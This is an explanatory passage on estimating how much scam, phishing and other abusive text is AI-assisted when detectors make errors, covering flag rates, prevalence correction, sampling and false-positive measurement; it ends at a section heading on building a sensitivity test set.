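# Estimating the share of real-world abuse that involves AI when detectors make errors

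## What a detector's flag rate measures

Spam, phishing, fake reviews and most online fraud depend on written text, and since late 2022 anyone with an internet connection has been able to get a language model to write it. Security companies, platforms and researchers want to know what fraction of abusive text is AI-assisted, meaning that a language model generated or revised it. They usually run a detector, a program that scores a text for signs of a language model's involvement, on a sample of messages. The percentage it flags is called the flag rate, and it differs from the actual share of AI-assisted text, sometimes by a factor of three or more.

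Nobody can look up the true share, because text carries no reliable label of its origin. Geng and Poibeau (2025) observe in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* that human and machine text differ in how they are produced. But an analyst can examine only the finished words, where the two overlap considerably. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, contrasts this with Alan Turing's imitation game, in which an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging messages and can always ask another question. A detector has to infer how a text was produced from a fixed string of words.

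Labels could in principle come from watermarks or voluntary disclosure instead. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that an AI company builds into its model's word choices so that software can recognise the output later. This requires the company's cooperation, which it may be reluctant to give. Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025), in *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, cite an internal OpenAI survey in which about 30% of ChatGPT users indicated they would use the product less if it had a watermark and a rival did not. Voluntary disclosure misses many cases. The paper also cites a count of 7,177 submitted manuscripts in which 36% of abstracts contained some AI-generated text, but only 9% of papers disclosed AI use. Scammers have even less reason to disclose it than scientists submitting to a journal.

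### Two kinds of detector

Detection research has focused mainly on supervised classifiers and zero-shot statistical methods (*AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, 2026).

A supervised classifier learns from texts whose origin its makers know. Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, describe how their company, Pangram Labs, builds one. They start with about 28 million documents dated 2021 or earlier, which people almost certainly wrote. For some of these, they prompt language models to write a "mirror", a text that closely matches the content of the original, so that the two differ mainly in origin. They train a neural network on the mixture. They then run the partly trained network over a large pool of human text, collect the documents it wrongly labels as AI, add these and their mirrors to the training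 set, and train again. According to *C-ReD* (2026), a benchmark for detecting AI text in Chinese, the performance of supervised methods depends on the quality and representativeness of their training data. Geng and Poibeau suspect that the machine-written text that detectors target comes mostly from common, direct prompts, which cover only part of what language models can produce. A scammer who gives a model twenty old scam letters and asks for variations may get text unlike anything in the training set.

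A zero-shot detector needs no such training. It measures how predictable a text is to an existing language model. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The text's log-perplexity is the average, over all its tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that actually came next. If each of those probabilities were one half, the log-perplexity would be 0.69; if each were one in a hundred, it would be 4.6. Language models favour likely tokens, so their output tends to have lower log-perplexity than human writing.

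Perplexity alone is misleading, however, because it also depends on the subject of the text. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a chatbot's answer to a request for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. Without the prompt, the answer is full of improbable word combinations, so its raw perplexity suggests a human author. The paper's detector, Binoculars, divides the text's log-perplexity by its cross-perplexity, which measures how improbable one model's next-token predictions are under a second, closely related model. The ratio shows how surprising the words are compared with what a machine would have written at the same points. The capybara passage has a perplexity well above the average for both human and machine text, but its Binoculars score is 0.73, below the paper's threshold of 0.901, so the detector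 correctly classifies it as machine text.

*C-ReD* notes that zero-shot methods typically still use some labelled data for calibration. Schnell points out that people writing in a second language, or in a field with standard formulations, also produce predictable prose. Scam emails that recycle a template could easily be predictable too.

Researchers can use both kinds of detector together. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) scored 5.1 million webpages with an open version of Pangram and also scored the English ones with Binoculars. They treat both outputs as imperfect indicators of where a text came from, which is the right way to treat any detector's output.

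Better engineering can reduce the errors but cannot always eliminate them. Schnell shows this by supposing that every text comes from one of two lotteries, one human and one AI, and that the detector's designer knows exactly how likely each text is under both. If some texts can come from either lottery, even this ideal detector makes mistakes. When the two sources are equally common, its average error can be no lower than

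½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 for two identical distributions to 1 for two that have no text in common. The quantity 1 − TV is the overlap, so an overlap of 10% means an error of at least 5%. Longer texts can carry more evidence and so reduce the overlap. That is little help with a two-line phishing message.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector's raw output is a score. *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (dos Reis, de Sousa and colleagues, 2020) sets out the usual convention, in which a higher score means the item is more likely to belong to the class of interest. (Binoculars scores run the other way, but reversing their sign makes them fit the convention.) The score need not equal the probability that the item belongs to that class. According to Schnell, a display reading "98% AI-generated" might be, among other things, a transformed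 model output, a percentile within a reference collection or an estimate of how many sentences look AI-like. The number is a probability only if someone has calibrated it as one, on text with a similar mix of human and AI writing.

The analyst turns scores into flags by picking a threshold and flagging every text that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more AI text but also flags more human text. Emi and Spero warn that a detector could look impressive simply by using a low threshold, so they compare products at a fixed false-alarm rate.

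Once the threshold is set, two probabilities describe the detector's performance on a given kind of text:

- **Sensitivity** is the probability that the detector flags an AI-assisted text.
- The **false-positive rate** is the probability that it flags a human-written text. Many papers give the specificity instead, which is one minus the false-positive rate.

Prevalence is the fraction of texts in the sample that are AI-assisted, which is what the analyst wants to estimate. The flag rate is the fraction that the detector flags. Epidemiologists call this the apparent prevalence.

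### Ten thousand scam emails

In a hypothetical sample of 10,000 scam emails, 200 are AI-assisted, a prevalence of 2%. A detector with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5% flags 160 of those 200 emails and 490 of the 9,800 written without AI. Its flag rate is 6.5%, more than three times the prevalence.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted | 160 | 40 | 200 |
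| Human-written | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| All emails | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

The analyst can observe only the bottom row, which shows a flag rate of 6.5%, more than three times the true share. Only 160 of the 650 flags, about a quarter, are correct. Human-written emails outnumber AI-assisted ones by 49 to 1, so the detector's small error rate on human-written emails produces more flags than its high success rate on AI-assisted ones.

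Collecting more emails would not correct this error. A million emails with the same mix would produce about 65,000 flags, which is still 6.5%. A conventional 95% interval around the original figure, allowing only for sampling error, is narrow but well above 2%, running from about 6.0% to 7.0%.

The detector's accuracy also doesn't show whether its flag rate is close to the true share of AI-assisted email. The detector classifies 9,470 of the 10,000 emails correctly, or 94.7%. A program that never flagged anything would be more accurate, at 98%, but would put the share of AI-assisted email at zero.

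A more sensitive detector has the same problem. Schnell works through a case with 95% sensitivity, the same 5% false-positive rate and 10,000 essays, of which AI wrote 1%. The detector flags about 590 essays, and about 95 of those flags, or 16%, are correct. If AI wrote half the essays, 95% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

### Why a good classifier can be a poor counter

The flag rate in the email example follows from a short equation:

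flag rate = sensitivity × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

An analyst who knows both error rates can solve this equation for the prevalence, which is the basis of the standard correction. The equation also shows how a detector's flag rate changes with the share of AI-assisted email in the sample when its error rates stay the same.

| True prevalence | Flag rate | Error in percentage points | Share of flags that are correct |
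|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | +5.0 | none |
| 2% | 6.5% | +4.5 | 25% |
| 10% | 12.5% | +2.5 | 64% |
| 20% | 20.0% | 0 | 80% |
| 50% | 42.5% | −7.5 | 94% |
| 80% | 65.0% | −15.0 | 98% |

At a prevalence of 20%, the flag rate is exactly right because the detector misses 400 AI-assisted emails and wrongly flags 400 human ones. At lower prevalence, false positives outnumber misses and the flag rate is too high; at higher prevalence, it is too low. The share of flags that are correct, shown in the last column, does not track the accuracy of the flag rate. One flag in five is wrong at 20% prevalence, where the flag rate is exact. At 50%, nearly every flag is correct, but the flag rate is 7.5 points too low.

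Detector errors also distort trends. If the share of AI-assisted scam email doubled from 2% to 4%, the flag rate would rise only from 6.5% to 8.0%, an increase of less than a quarter. In a test sample that happened to be 20% AI-assisted, the flag rate would match the true share, so an analyst who tested the detector there would have no hint that the two would differ at a prevalence of 2%.

Classifying texts and estimating a share are therefore separate tasks. A teacher who suspects one essay needs the right answer for that essay, but an analyst estimating a share can tolerate individual mistakes if they balance or their size is known. Dos Reis and colleagues give an example with 1,500 items, 1,000 of them positive. Their classifier misses 170 positives and wrongly flags 170 negatives, so its accuracy is 77%, but its count of positives is exactly 1,000. A good classifier can also give wrong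 counts. In *Counting Positives Accurately Despite Inaccurate Classification*, Forman (2005) trained a text classifier on equal numbers of positive and negative examples. It scored nearly 90% on the F-measure, a standard summary of classification quality, but its counts became too high or too low once the test set departed from the even split.

Forman calls it "ill-conceived" to move the threshold until false positives and misses balance, because the balance depends on the prevalence, which is unknown. Tasche (2016), in *Does quantification without adjustments work?*, reaches a similar conclusion about classifiers built specially for counting. Their raw counts can work in principle if the classifier is properly calibrated and the prevalence in the new data is the same, or nearly the same, as in the training data, but confirming that the prevalences match requires already knowing roughly what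 the new one is.

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they use an imperfect screening test to estimate how common a disease is. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of prevalence and set out how to correct it. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies this correction to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, but it is very uncertain because the data on the test's errors included only 32 uninfected people. The correction can also raise an estimate, as *The apparent prevalence, the true prevalence* (Habibzadeh, Habibzadeh and Yadollahie, 2022) shows with a coronavirus antibody survey in Andorra. The survey's test missed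 some past infections and produced no false positives in its validation study, so the estimate rises from 9.7% to 10.5%.

In machine learning, estimating class shares is called quantification. Forman's paper helped to establish the field, though Tasche traces awareness of the underlying problem back to at least 1966. *Learning to Quantify*, by Esuli, Fabris and colleagues, is a book-length survey of the subject. Some studies of AI text still publish the flagged share uncorrected. Visokay and colleagues criticise a Pew Research Center study of English-language webpages for doing this, arguing that such figures reflect the detector's biases.

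The HIV researchers could check the rapid test against a better laboratory test, but no equivalent exists for text collected since language models came into wide use. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) could measure false positives on its own material, using college admissions essays submitted before ChatGPT's release. For the AI text that detectors miss, it had to refer to earlier work on text written entirely by AI, because nobody knows which of the later applicants had help from a language model.

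## Defining the share to be estimated and drawing the sample

"Help from a language model" can mean that a model wrote an entire text or only fixed two commas. Before running a detector, an analyst has to decide how much help counts, whether to count messages or something else, and which messages the share should describe. These choices can change the estimate more than the detector's errors do.

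### What counts as AI-assisted

Geng and Poibeau found no consistent definition of AI-generated text among researchers. One definition they list covers any natural-language text that a machine produced, modified or extended, which would include letters from a 1990s mail-merge program. Another covers only cohesive, grammatical and pertinent text, so it would exclude a garbled scam email even if a language model wrote every word. Visokay and colleagues count text "generated with or revised by language models", which includes the garbled email but not the mail-merge letters.

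The same corpus can give different shares depending on the definition. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran Pangram on 186,507 articles that newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. Pangram labelled 5.2% of them AI-generated and about 4% mixed, meaning that some passages looked human and others machine-written. Counting the mixed articles raises AI's share from 5.2% to 9.1%. The definition matters far more for the 44,803 opinion pieces they collected from three national newspapers. Pangram labelled 0.11% of those AI-generated and 0.85% mixed, so counting the mixed ones multiplies the share by almost nine.

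As Russell and colleagues point out, a "mixed" label also doesn't specify what the model did. *MixDetect* (2026), a method for locating AI edits word by word, treats the extent of editing and its intensity as separate quantities. A model might completely rewrite one sentence of a scam email, or lightly correct every sentence. An analyst who wants to count only substantial editing has to choose a cut-off for extent, intensity, or both.

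In practice, the line is often just a threshold on a detector's score. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, the Pew study mentioned earlier, looked for "significant signs of AI authorship" with Pangram's open model, which scores text from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI). Under Pew Research Center's methodology, a page counts if it scores 0.2 or more. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* uses two cut-offs on a similar score, 0.16 and 0.63, to separate human, AI-edited and AI-generated text. A text scoring 0.18 would count as human under Pew's rule and as AI-edited under the other. Pew chose its threshold to match the results of Pangram's commercial model, and the other paper's cut-offs gave the best classification on a test set, so neither choice reflects a judgement about how much AI help matters.

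Translation is harder to classify. A scammer may write a message in one language and have a model translate it into English. Most broad definitions would count the result as AI-assisted, but a detector may not flag it. Russell and colleagues had GPT-4.1 translate 300 English articles into 12 other languages and ran the detector again. Its classification of whether an article involved AI matched the English result in 83.2% of cases, and translation removed an AI flag much more often than it added one. Humans had written 100 of the English articles. The detector classified most translations of these as human-written, although all of them were AI-assisted if machine translation counts. An analyst can exclude translation from the definition or accept a much lower sensitivity to it, but should state which.

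A program that inserts names into a fixed letter template is not a language model, so its letters count as human-written if a person wrote the template. If a model wrote the template, every copy counts as AI-assisted, even though the model ran only once.

### Messages, campaigns, people and money

Suppose that 100 scam campaigns send 10,000 messages in a month. One campaign uses a language model to write 4,000 of them, all variants of the same lure, and people write the messages for the other 99. AI's share is 40% of messages but 1% of campaigns. The share of messages describes what arrives in inboxes, while the share of campaigns is closer to the fraction of operations that have adopted AI.

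Real phishing is also concentrated in a small share of campaigns. Luo, Young and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing the Networks Sending Enterprise Phishing Emails*, studied more than 800,000 phishing emails that reached companies' mail accounts during three months in 2020 and 2021. Each month had between 67,000 and 81,000 campaigns, and the largest 1,000 accounted for over 40% of the emails. If the senders behind a few of these large campaigns switched to language models, AI's share of messages could rise sharply while its share of campaigns barely changed.

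The campaign count depends on how the analyst groups messages. *Phishing Codebook* (2024) defines a campaign as a large number of emails from a common source in a single attack, but the source is usually hidden. Luo and colleagues group emails that have the same sender address and the same subject line, ignoring capitals, spaces and symbols. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry association, counts campaigns by the number of different subject lines in its *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026). A model that writes 4,000 variants of an email may also give each one its own subject line, and either rule would then count one campaign as 4,000.

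| Unit | AI-assisted | Total | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 4,000 | 10,000 | 40% |
| Campaigns, grouped by true source | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| Campaigns, grouped by subject line | 4,000 | 4,099 | 98% |

Links, attachments and payment accounts may be better clues than wording to which messages belong to the same campaign, because a language model can't vary them as easily. Even so, *EPhishCADE* (2025), which proposes a way to detect phishing campaigns, calls the task an open challenge. Counting the people behind the campaigns is harder still. Infosecurity Magazine's *Scripted Sparrow Sends Millions of BEC Emails Each Month* describes a gang that poses as executive coaching firms and sends companies fake invoices. It has used at least 119 domains and 245 webmail addresses, so grouping messages by sender would make it look like hundreds of operations. One APWG member company observed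 an 88% quarterly rise in wire-transfer scams, and APWG attributes much of that rise to this gang. If one gang started using a language model, it could therefore shift the share of scam messages that involve AI across the whole industry.

An analyst could also count victims or money. According to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*, complaints that mentioned AI made up 2.2% of all complaints to the FBI (22,364 of 1,008,597) but 4.3% of the losses ($893 million of $20.9 billion). For webpages, an analyst could count pages or how often people see them. Visokay and colleagues estimated exposure from links and found that the most heavily linked websites hold 4.2% of pages but 30.2% of exposure. AI text is least common on those sites, so it probably makes up a smaller share of what people see than of all pages.

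### What a filter caught or a victim reported

Most collections of abusive text contain only messages that a filter caught or a recipient reported. If AI-assisted messages are more or less likely to be included than human-written ones, the collection's AI share will differ from the share among all abusive messages sent.

Let p be AI's share of all abusive messages, c1 the chance that an AI-assisted message enters the collection, and c0 the chance for a human-written one. Out of N messages, pN are AI-assisted, and p·c1·N of those enter the collection. So do (1 − p)·c0·N human-written messages. AI's share of the collection is therefore

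observed share = p·c1 / (p·c1 + (1 − p)·c0)

Suppose 30% of 10,000 scam emails are AI-assisted, and a filter catches 60% of those but 90% of the human-written ones. A collection of the caught emails will contain 1,800 AI-assisted emails and 6,300 human-written ones, so the observed AI-assisted share will be 22%. Of the 1,900 emails the filter misses, 63% are AI-assisted.

A perfect detector would still give 22%, because that is the correct share for the emails in the collection. Correcting for a detector's false positives and misses can therefore recover the 22% but not the 30%.

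The bias depends only on the ratio of c1 to c0. In the example, the true ratio of AI-assisted to human-written email is 3 to 7, and multiplying it by 0.6/0.9 gives 2 to 7. A collection can therefore miss nearly everything and still give the right share if it misses the same proportion of each kind. According to Cloud Security Alliance, employees report 1.46% of the attacks they read in one class of email attack. If they reported 1.5% of human-written attacks and 1% of AI-assisted ones, the observed share would again be 22% instead of 30%.

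Changes in filtering can also create a false trend. If a security company improved its filter so that it also caught 90% of AI-assisted emails, the observed share would rise from 22% to 30% even if scammers changed nothing.

It is unclear which way the bias usually runs. Columbia Engineering reports on a study of AI-written spam whose lead author says attackers mainly use AI to remove typos and grammatical errors, which makes spam harder to detect. That would make c1 lower than c0. However, *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) describes an earlier filter that was trained only on classic phishing and harmless emails but still achieved an F-measure of 91% on a set that included 333 targeted phishing emails written by a language model.

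Matched pairs of emails could help measure the ratio. In *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2025) used language models to produce 23,100 variants of real emails. An analyst could run the originals and variants through the same filter and compare how many of each it catches, although scammers may use different prompts from those in the study. Without such a test, the analyst can at least give a range. If the observed share is 22% and c1 could be anywhere from half to twice c0, the true share lies between about 12% and 36%.

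An email had to pass two selections to enter Luo and colleagues' collection. It first had to get past any outside filter the company used, and about three quarters of the companies had one. Detectors from the security company Barracuda then had to label it as phishing based on its text and links. A well-disguised email is more likely to pass the first step and less likely to pass the second, so the overall bias could go either way. A new detector that looked at the sending networks found 3–5% more attacks, all missed by the existing detectors, so the collection is incomplete.

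Fraud reports are also very incomplete. According to the UK's Office for National Statistics, the public reporting service Action Fraud recorded 299,046 offences in the year to March 2025. Victim Support cites a survey estimate of about 4.2 million fraud incidents in England and Wales for the same year. The recorded number is about 7% of the survey estimate, though the two don't cover exactly the same crimes. The survey doesn't rely on victims to report fraud, because interviewers ask a sample of households what has happened to them. But it excludes fraud against businesses, and few victims can tell whether a language model wrote the message that fooled them.

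Summaries often misstate the population a figure describes. OECD's *AI Now Generates Majority of Global Spam and Malicious Emails* (2025), an AI-written entry in an incident database, presents a figure as worldwide even though it comes from emails that Barracuda had detected.

### Messages the detector cannot score

Detectors need a certain amount of text, preferably in a language they can handle. Analysts usually drop text that doesn't qualify, so the estimated share applies only to the rest. Visokay and colleagues kept only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, which were 58% of the pages in their archive. They estimate that 24% of the eligible pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. This exclusion is reasonable for webpages because it mostly removes menus and login screens. But the same cutoff would exclude a 120-character scam text message, which a study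 of abuse ought to count.

If the analyst can score a fraction k of the messages, and AI's share among those is s, then AI's share of all the messages lies between

k·s and k·s + (1 − k)

The lower limit assumes that none of the dropped messages were AI-assisted, and the upper limit assumes that all of them were. A scam study that kept 58% of its messages and found AI in 24% of those could place the overall share only between 14% and 56%. A minimum length can also bias the share among the remaining messages. If models write longer messages than people do, a larger share of the models' messages will meet the minimum.

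Leaving out some languages can make the estimate too high or too low. Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI was involved in 32.8% of pages entirely in English but only 17.0% of pages with no English, so an English-only study would overstate the share for the whole web. Russell and colleagues found the opposite pattern among the newspaper articles. Pangram flagged 8.0% of those in English and 31.0% of those in other languages.

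Images and attachments are easy to overlook. Scripted Sparrow puts a fake email thread in the body of its message and attaches the invoice and a tax form as PDFs. A study that collects only body text can't determine whether AI wrote either document.

An analyst might also want to exclude text that is too old to be AI-written. Using one detector on one sample from July 2026, Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI in 10% of all pages, but in 35% of those published after ChatGPT's release. However, only 10–15% of pages in such samples carry a publication date, and Pew cautions that these pages are not a random subset of the web.

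### Drawing and weighting the sample

The simplest design gives every message in the population the same chance of selection. Pew drew 10,000 English-language pages at random from each of 49 web snapshots taken by Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive. With 10,000 pages, the sampling error on a flag rate of 10% is only about 0.6 percentage points either way.

A simple random sample may contain very few examples of a small group, so Visokay and colleagues sampled in two stages. For each snapshot they took all of the roughly 900 most heavily linked domains and a random selection of the others, then sampled pages within each chosen domain. A page's overall chance of selection is its domain's chance multiplied by the page's chance within that domain. If a domain has a 1 in 10 chance and a page on it has a 1 in 20 chance, the page has a 1 in 200 chance overall and should count as 200 pages. If the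 domain was certain to be included, the page should count as only 20. Weighting all pages equally would give too much influence to the most heavily linked sites, where AI text is rarest, and make the estimate too low.

Samples spread over time need weights as well. APWG counted 18,666 phishing email campaigns in April 2026, 20,129 in May and 45,156 in June. Without weights, equal monthly samples would count June as a third of the quarter, although it had more than half of the campaigns.

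Deduplication, a routine step in cleaning data, can drastically change the estimated share. In the invented case, suppose each of the 99 human campaigns sends only identical copies of its own text. Removing duplicates leaves 99 human texts and 4,000 AI variants, so AI's share rises from 40% to 98%. The analyst can save effort by scoring each distinct text once, but should then weight each result by the text's number of copies to recover the share of messages.

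Large campaigns also make a sample less informative than you would expect from its size. About 200 of 500 randomly chosen messages would come from the single AI-assisted campaign. The sample would estimate AI's share of that month's messages to within about four percentage points, but the share could fall to zero the next month if one sender stopped. Sampling ten campaigns at random would be worse, since it would miss the AI-assisted one nine times out of ten. A better plan is to include every very large campaign and sample the small ones, with weights, much as Visokay and colleagues did with domains.

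### AI involvement and AI's effect

Even a perfect estimate of AI's share shows only how often a language model was involved, not how much abuse or harm would disappear if scammers had no language models.

Suppose 1% of recipients fall for the 4,000 AI-written messages, giving 40 victims. Without a model, the sender might have sent 4,000 copies of an old template and fooled the same number of people. AI's share of messages would be 40%, but AI would have caused no additional harm. Alternatively, the sender might have managed only 1,000 messages and 10 victims without a model, in which case the model accounts for 30 of the 40 victims, although a detector's results would be the same as in the first case.

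An estimate of AI's effect therefore needs a comparison with what would have happened without AI. AI could change the number of messages, the fraction that succeed and the average loss. Most of the evidence concerns success rates, and it is mixed. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) found that emails written by language models were convincing but succeeded less often than emails that people had crafted with specialised methods. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* describes another study in which AI-written and human-written emails worked equally well, with nearly 10% of recipients giving away their login details. If both kinds succeed equally often, any added harm would have to come from sending more messages or choosing better targets.

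*SoK* (2025), a survey of research on AI-written phishing, notes that most studies judge whether the text looks plausible, while fewer measure clicks, disclosures or payments. It also finds that researchers rarely compare automated phishing with a matched manual effort, which is needed to tell whether automation improves results as well as producing more messages. The OECD entry moves from AI's share of spam to increased cybercrime risks without either kind of evidence. The $893 million in the FBI's figures is money lost in schemes where the complaint mentioned AI, and some victims might have lost the same money without AI.

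Researchers can measure success rates by sending test emails to staff at consenting organisations, with each recipient randomly assigned an email written by either a person or a model from the same brief. To measure volume, researchers would need to track senders before and after they adopted AI and compare them with similar senders who did not, because scam volumes also change for other reasons.

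## Measuring the detector's error rates on the text being studied

A detector's sensitivity and false-positive rate hold for one threshold and one kind of text, so correcting the flag rate for scam emails requires both rates measured on scam emails. Most published rates come from essays, news articles and other carefully written text, and the rates on other material can be very different. The false-positive rate is fairly easy to measure because analysts can use emails from before capable language models, nearly all of which were written by people. Sensitivity is harder to measure because analysts rarely have real scams they know are AI-written.

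### Why published error rates do not carry over

Visokay and colleagues set the threshold for Pangram's open model so that it flagged 1% of the human-written texts in a benchmark, a collection of labelled texts for testing detectors. They then ran it on webpages from 2019 to 2021, and it flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages and 28.5% of the pages that combined English with another language. An analyst who trusted the 1% figure would have concluded that more than a quarter of the bilingual pages involved AI at a time when almost none did.

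Vendors' figures have the same weakness. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) notes that vendors advertise false-positive rates below 1% on benchmarks. A rate can be accurate for a benchmark and still be a poor guide to errors on spam. Vendors may also exclude some kinds of text. According to *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026), the documentation for Pangram 4.1 puts AI translations and reference lists outside the detector's scope and warns of errors from extracting text from PDFs. Pangram's published rates therefore don't cover a scam email that a model translated, and they may not hold for a fake invoice in a PDF.

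An independent audit avoids the vendor's conflict of interest, but it still measures error rates on different text from the text being studied. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) used Pangram to look for AI use in financial analysts' reports, citing an outside audit in which it was the only detector that could keep false positives to 0.5% without losing accuracy. This is a sensible way to choose a detector, but the 0.5% figure applies to the audit's texts, and financial reports full of standard phrases could have a different rate.

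One detector's false-positive rate is also a poor guide to another's. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 detectors with their standard settings on academic manuscripts written by non-native English speakers between 2018 and 2022. The false-positive rates ranged from 0.0% for Binoculars to 100% for a detector based on how highly a language model ranks each word. A rate of 100% mainly shows that the standard threshold is useless for academic prose. The same detector might separate human from AI text quite well at another threshold, so analysts have good reason to set their own.

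Sensitivity depends on which model wrote the text. Geng and Poibeau cite a test of how often Binoculars ranked a random AI text above a random human one, where guessing would give 50%. It did so 55% of the time for text from Anthropic's Claude and at least 88% of the time for text from several other models.

### False positives in text from the control period

To measure false positives, an analyst runs the detector on text of the same kind from the control period, where almost every flag is a mistake. The old text should come through the same channel and filter as the new text, and the analyst should apply the same cleaning, minimum length and language rules to both. The detector's version and threshold must also match. For example, the phishing emails from 2020 and 2021 that Luo and colleagues studied would suit a later study of phishing that reached company mailboxes, but not one of scam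 text messages.

The control period has to end before AI text became common. Visokay and colleagues used 30 web snapshots from January 2019 to December 2021, before OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models. Earlier models had already produced some web text, and counting that text as human makes the measured false-positive rate too high and later estimates of AI's share too low. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* could include applications from late 2022 in its control period because ChatGPT came out one day before the deadline of 1 December. The earlier cut-off is safer for spam, since developers could already use other language models before ChatGPT's release.

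Control-period text can also reveal where a detector makes most of its mistakes. The web study measured these false-positive rates:

| Pages from 2019–2021 | Pangram's open model | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| English only, all | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| English and another language | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| English only, .com | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| English only, .gov | 3.4% | 4.7% |
| English only, .edu | 2.2% | 4.9% |
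| English only, 500–900 characters | 3.7% | 6.9% |
| English only, 900–1,800 characters | 2.2% | 3.4% |
| English only, over 1,800 characters | 5.9% | 1.3% |

Neither detector is better in every case. An analyst who applied the open model's overall false positive rate of 4.5% to .edu pages would estimate twice as many false positives as there were.

The open model's mistakes also clustered within websites. Visokay and colleagues think site templates may have triggered the model, rather than the content of the text. Scam emails could show the same pattern, because a detector that wrongly flags one template will flag every copy. The measured error rate would then depend heavily on which templates were circulating in the control period.

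It is worth checking that the control text is human. Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram 4, a newer commercial detector, on 670 random pages from each of the 30 snapshots. It flagged only 2 of the 20,100 pages. The open model flagged 1,593, and none of them were the pages Pangram 4 flagged. If the open model had been finding early AI text, Pangram 4 should have flagged many of the same pages, so the open model's flags were almost certainly errors.

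The result also suggests that Pangram 4 has a false-positive rate of about 0.01% on such pages, far below the open model's. The rate may be somewhat higher on newer pages. Pangram Labs trained an earlier detector on human documents from 2021 or before, so Pangram 4 may have learned from some of these pages or similar ones. People's writing may also have changed since 2021, and error rates measured in a control period wouldn't reflect that.

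An analyst who has no old text of the right kind, for example because the platform being studied opened in 2024, can use similar text from an older platform or watch people write. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues, 2026) had each participant write one text without a language model, under supervision in a purpose-built editor. This method gives reliable labels for current human writing, but only for a small number of essays, written by volunteers rather than scammers.

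The analyst must measure error rates for the unit the study counts. The admissions study reports the share of applicants with at least one flagged essay, and each applicant submitted five. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of human-written essays, and its errors were independent, it would flag at least one essay from 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%, of applicants who had used no AI. A study that counted a scam campaign as AI-assisted after a single flagged message would have a much higher false positive rate, because campaigns can contain thousands of messages.

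### How many texts are enough

A detector that flags none of the texts in a control sample can still have a false-positive rate above zero. If the true rate is f, the chance of no flags in n independent texts is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for f gives approximately

f = 3/n

By the rule of three, a detector with no false positives in 500 texts could still have a false positive rate as high as about 0.6%, since any higher rate would have produced at least one false positive more than 95% of the time.

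*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) studied AI-written pages among the sources that AI search engines cite. It tested Pangram and GPTZero, another commercial detector, on 200 human texts from RAID, a large public benchmark. Neither detector flagged any, and the paper reports a false-positive rate of zero. By the rule of three, the rate on such texts could be as high as 1.5%. That would hardly matter in a study where half the pages were flagged, but if only 2% were flagged, false positives could account for three quarters of the flagged pages.

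The table shows how precision improves with sample size. The last two columns give conventional 95% margins of error.

| Texts tested | Highest plausible rate after no flags | Margin if the false-positive rate is 5% | Margin if sensitivity is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | ±3.0 points | ±5.5 points |
| 500 | 0.6% | ±1.9 points | ±3.5 points |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | ±1.0 point | ±1.8 points |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | ±0.4 points | ±0.8 points |

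All these figures assume that the texts are independent. If 500 old scam emails are copies of 25 templates, the analyst has in effect tested the detector on about 25 texts, and its false positive rate could be about 11% even if it flagged none of the emails. A report on a detector's false positives should therefore give the number of distinct templates or campaigns as well as the number of messages.

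Sample size also limits how accurately an analyst can set a threshold. In *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*, Li, Chakraborty and Tewari (2026) used human texts to set thresholds for seven detectors, aiming for a 5% false positive rate. They then measured the actual rate on other human texts from the same source. They did this for nine combinations of data set and language model.

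| | Texts used to set the threshold | Texts used to test it | Target rate | Achieved rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine combinations | 500 | 2,000 | 5% | 2.9% to 7.0% |
| RAID | 2,574 | 5,149 | 5% | 4.6% to 6.0% |

Chance alone would put most results between about 2.9% and 7.1% in the first experiment and between 4.0% and 6.0% in the second. So the thresholds worked about as well as the sample sizes allowed, because the texts used to set and test them were of the same kind. A rise from 1% on a benchmark to 28.5% on bilingual webpages is too large to be due to chance.

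An analyst with enough control text can follow the same procedure by setting the threshold on one part and measuring the false-positive rate on the rest. Copies of a template should all go into the same part, because otherwise the rate would be measured partly on copies of text used to set the threshold.

### Building a test set for sensitivity

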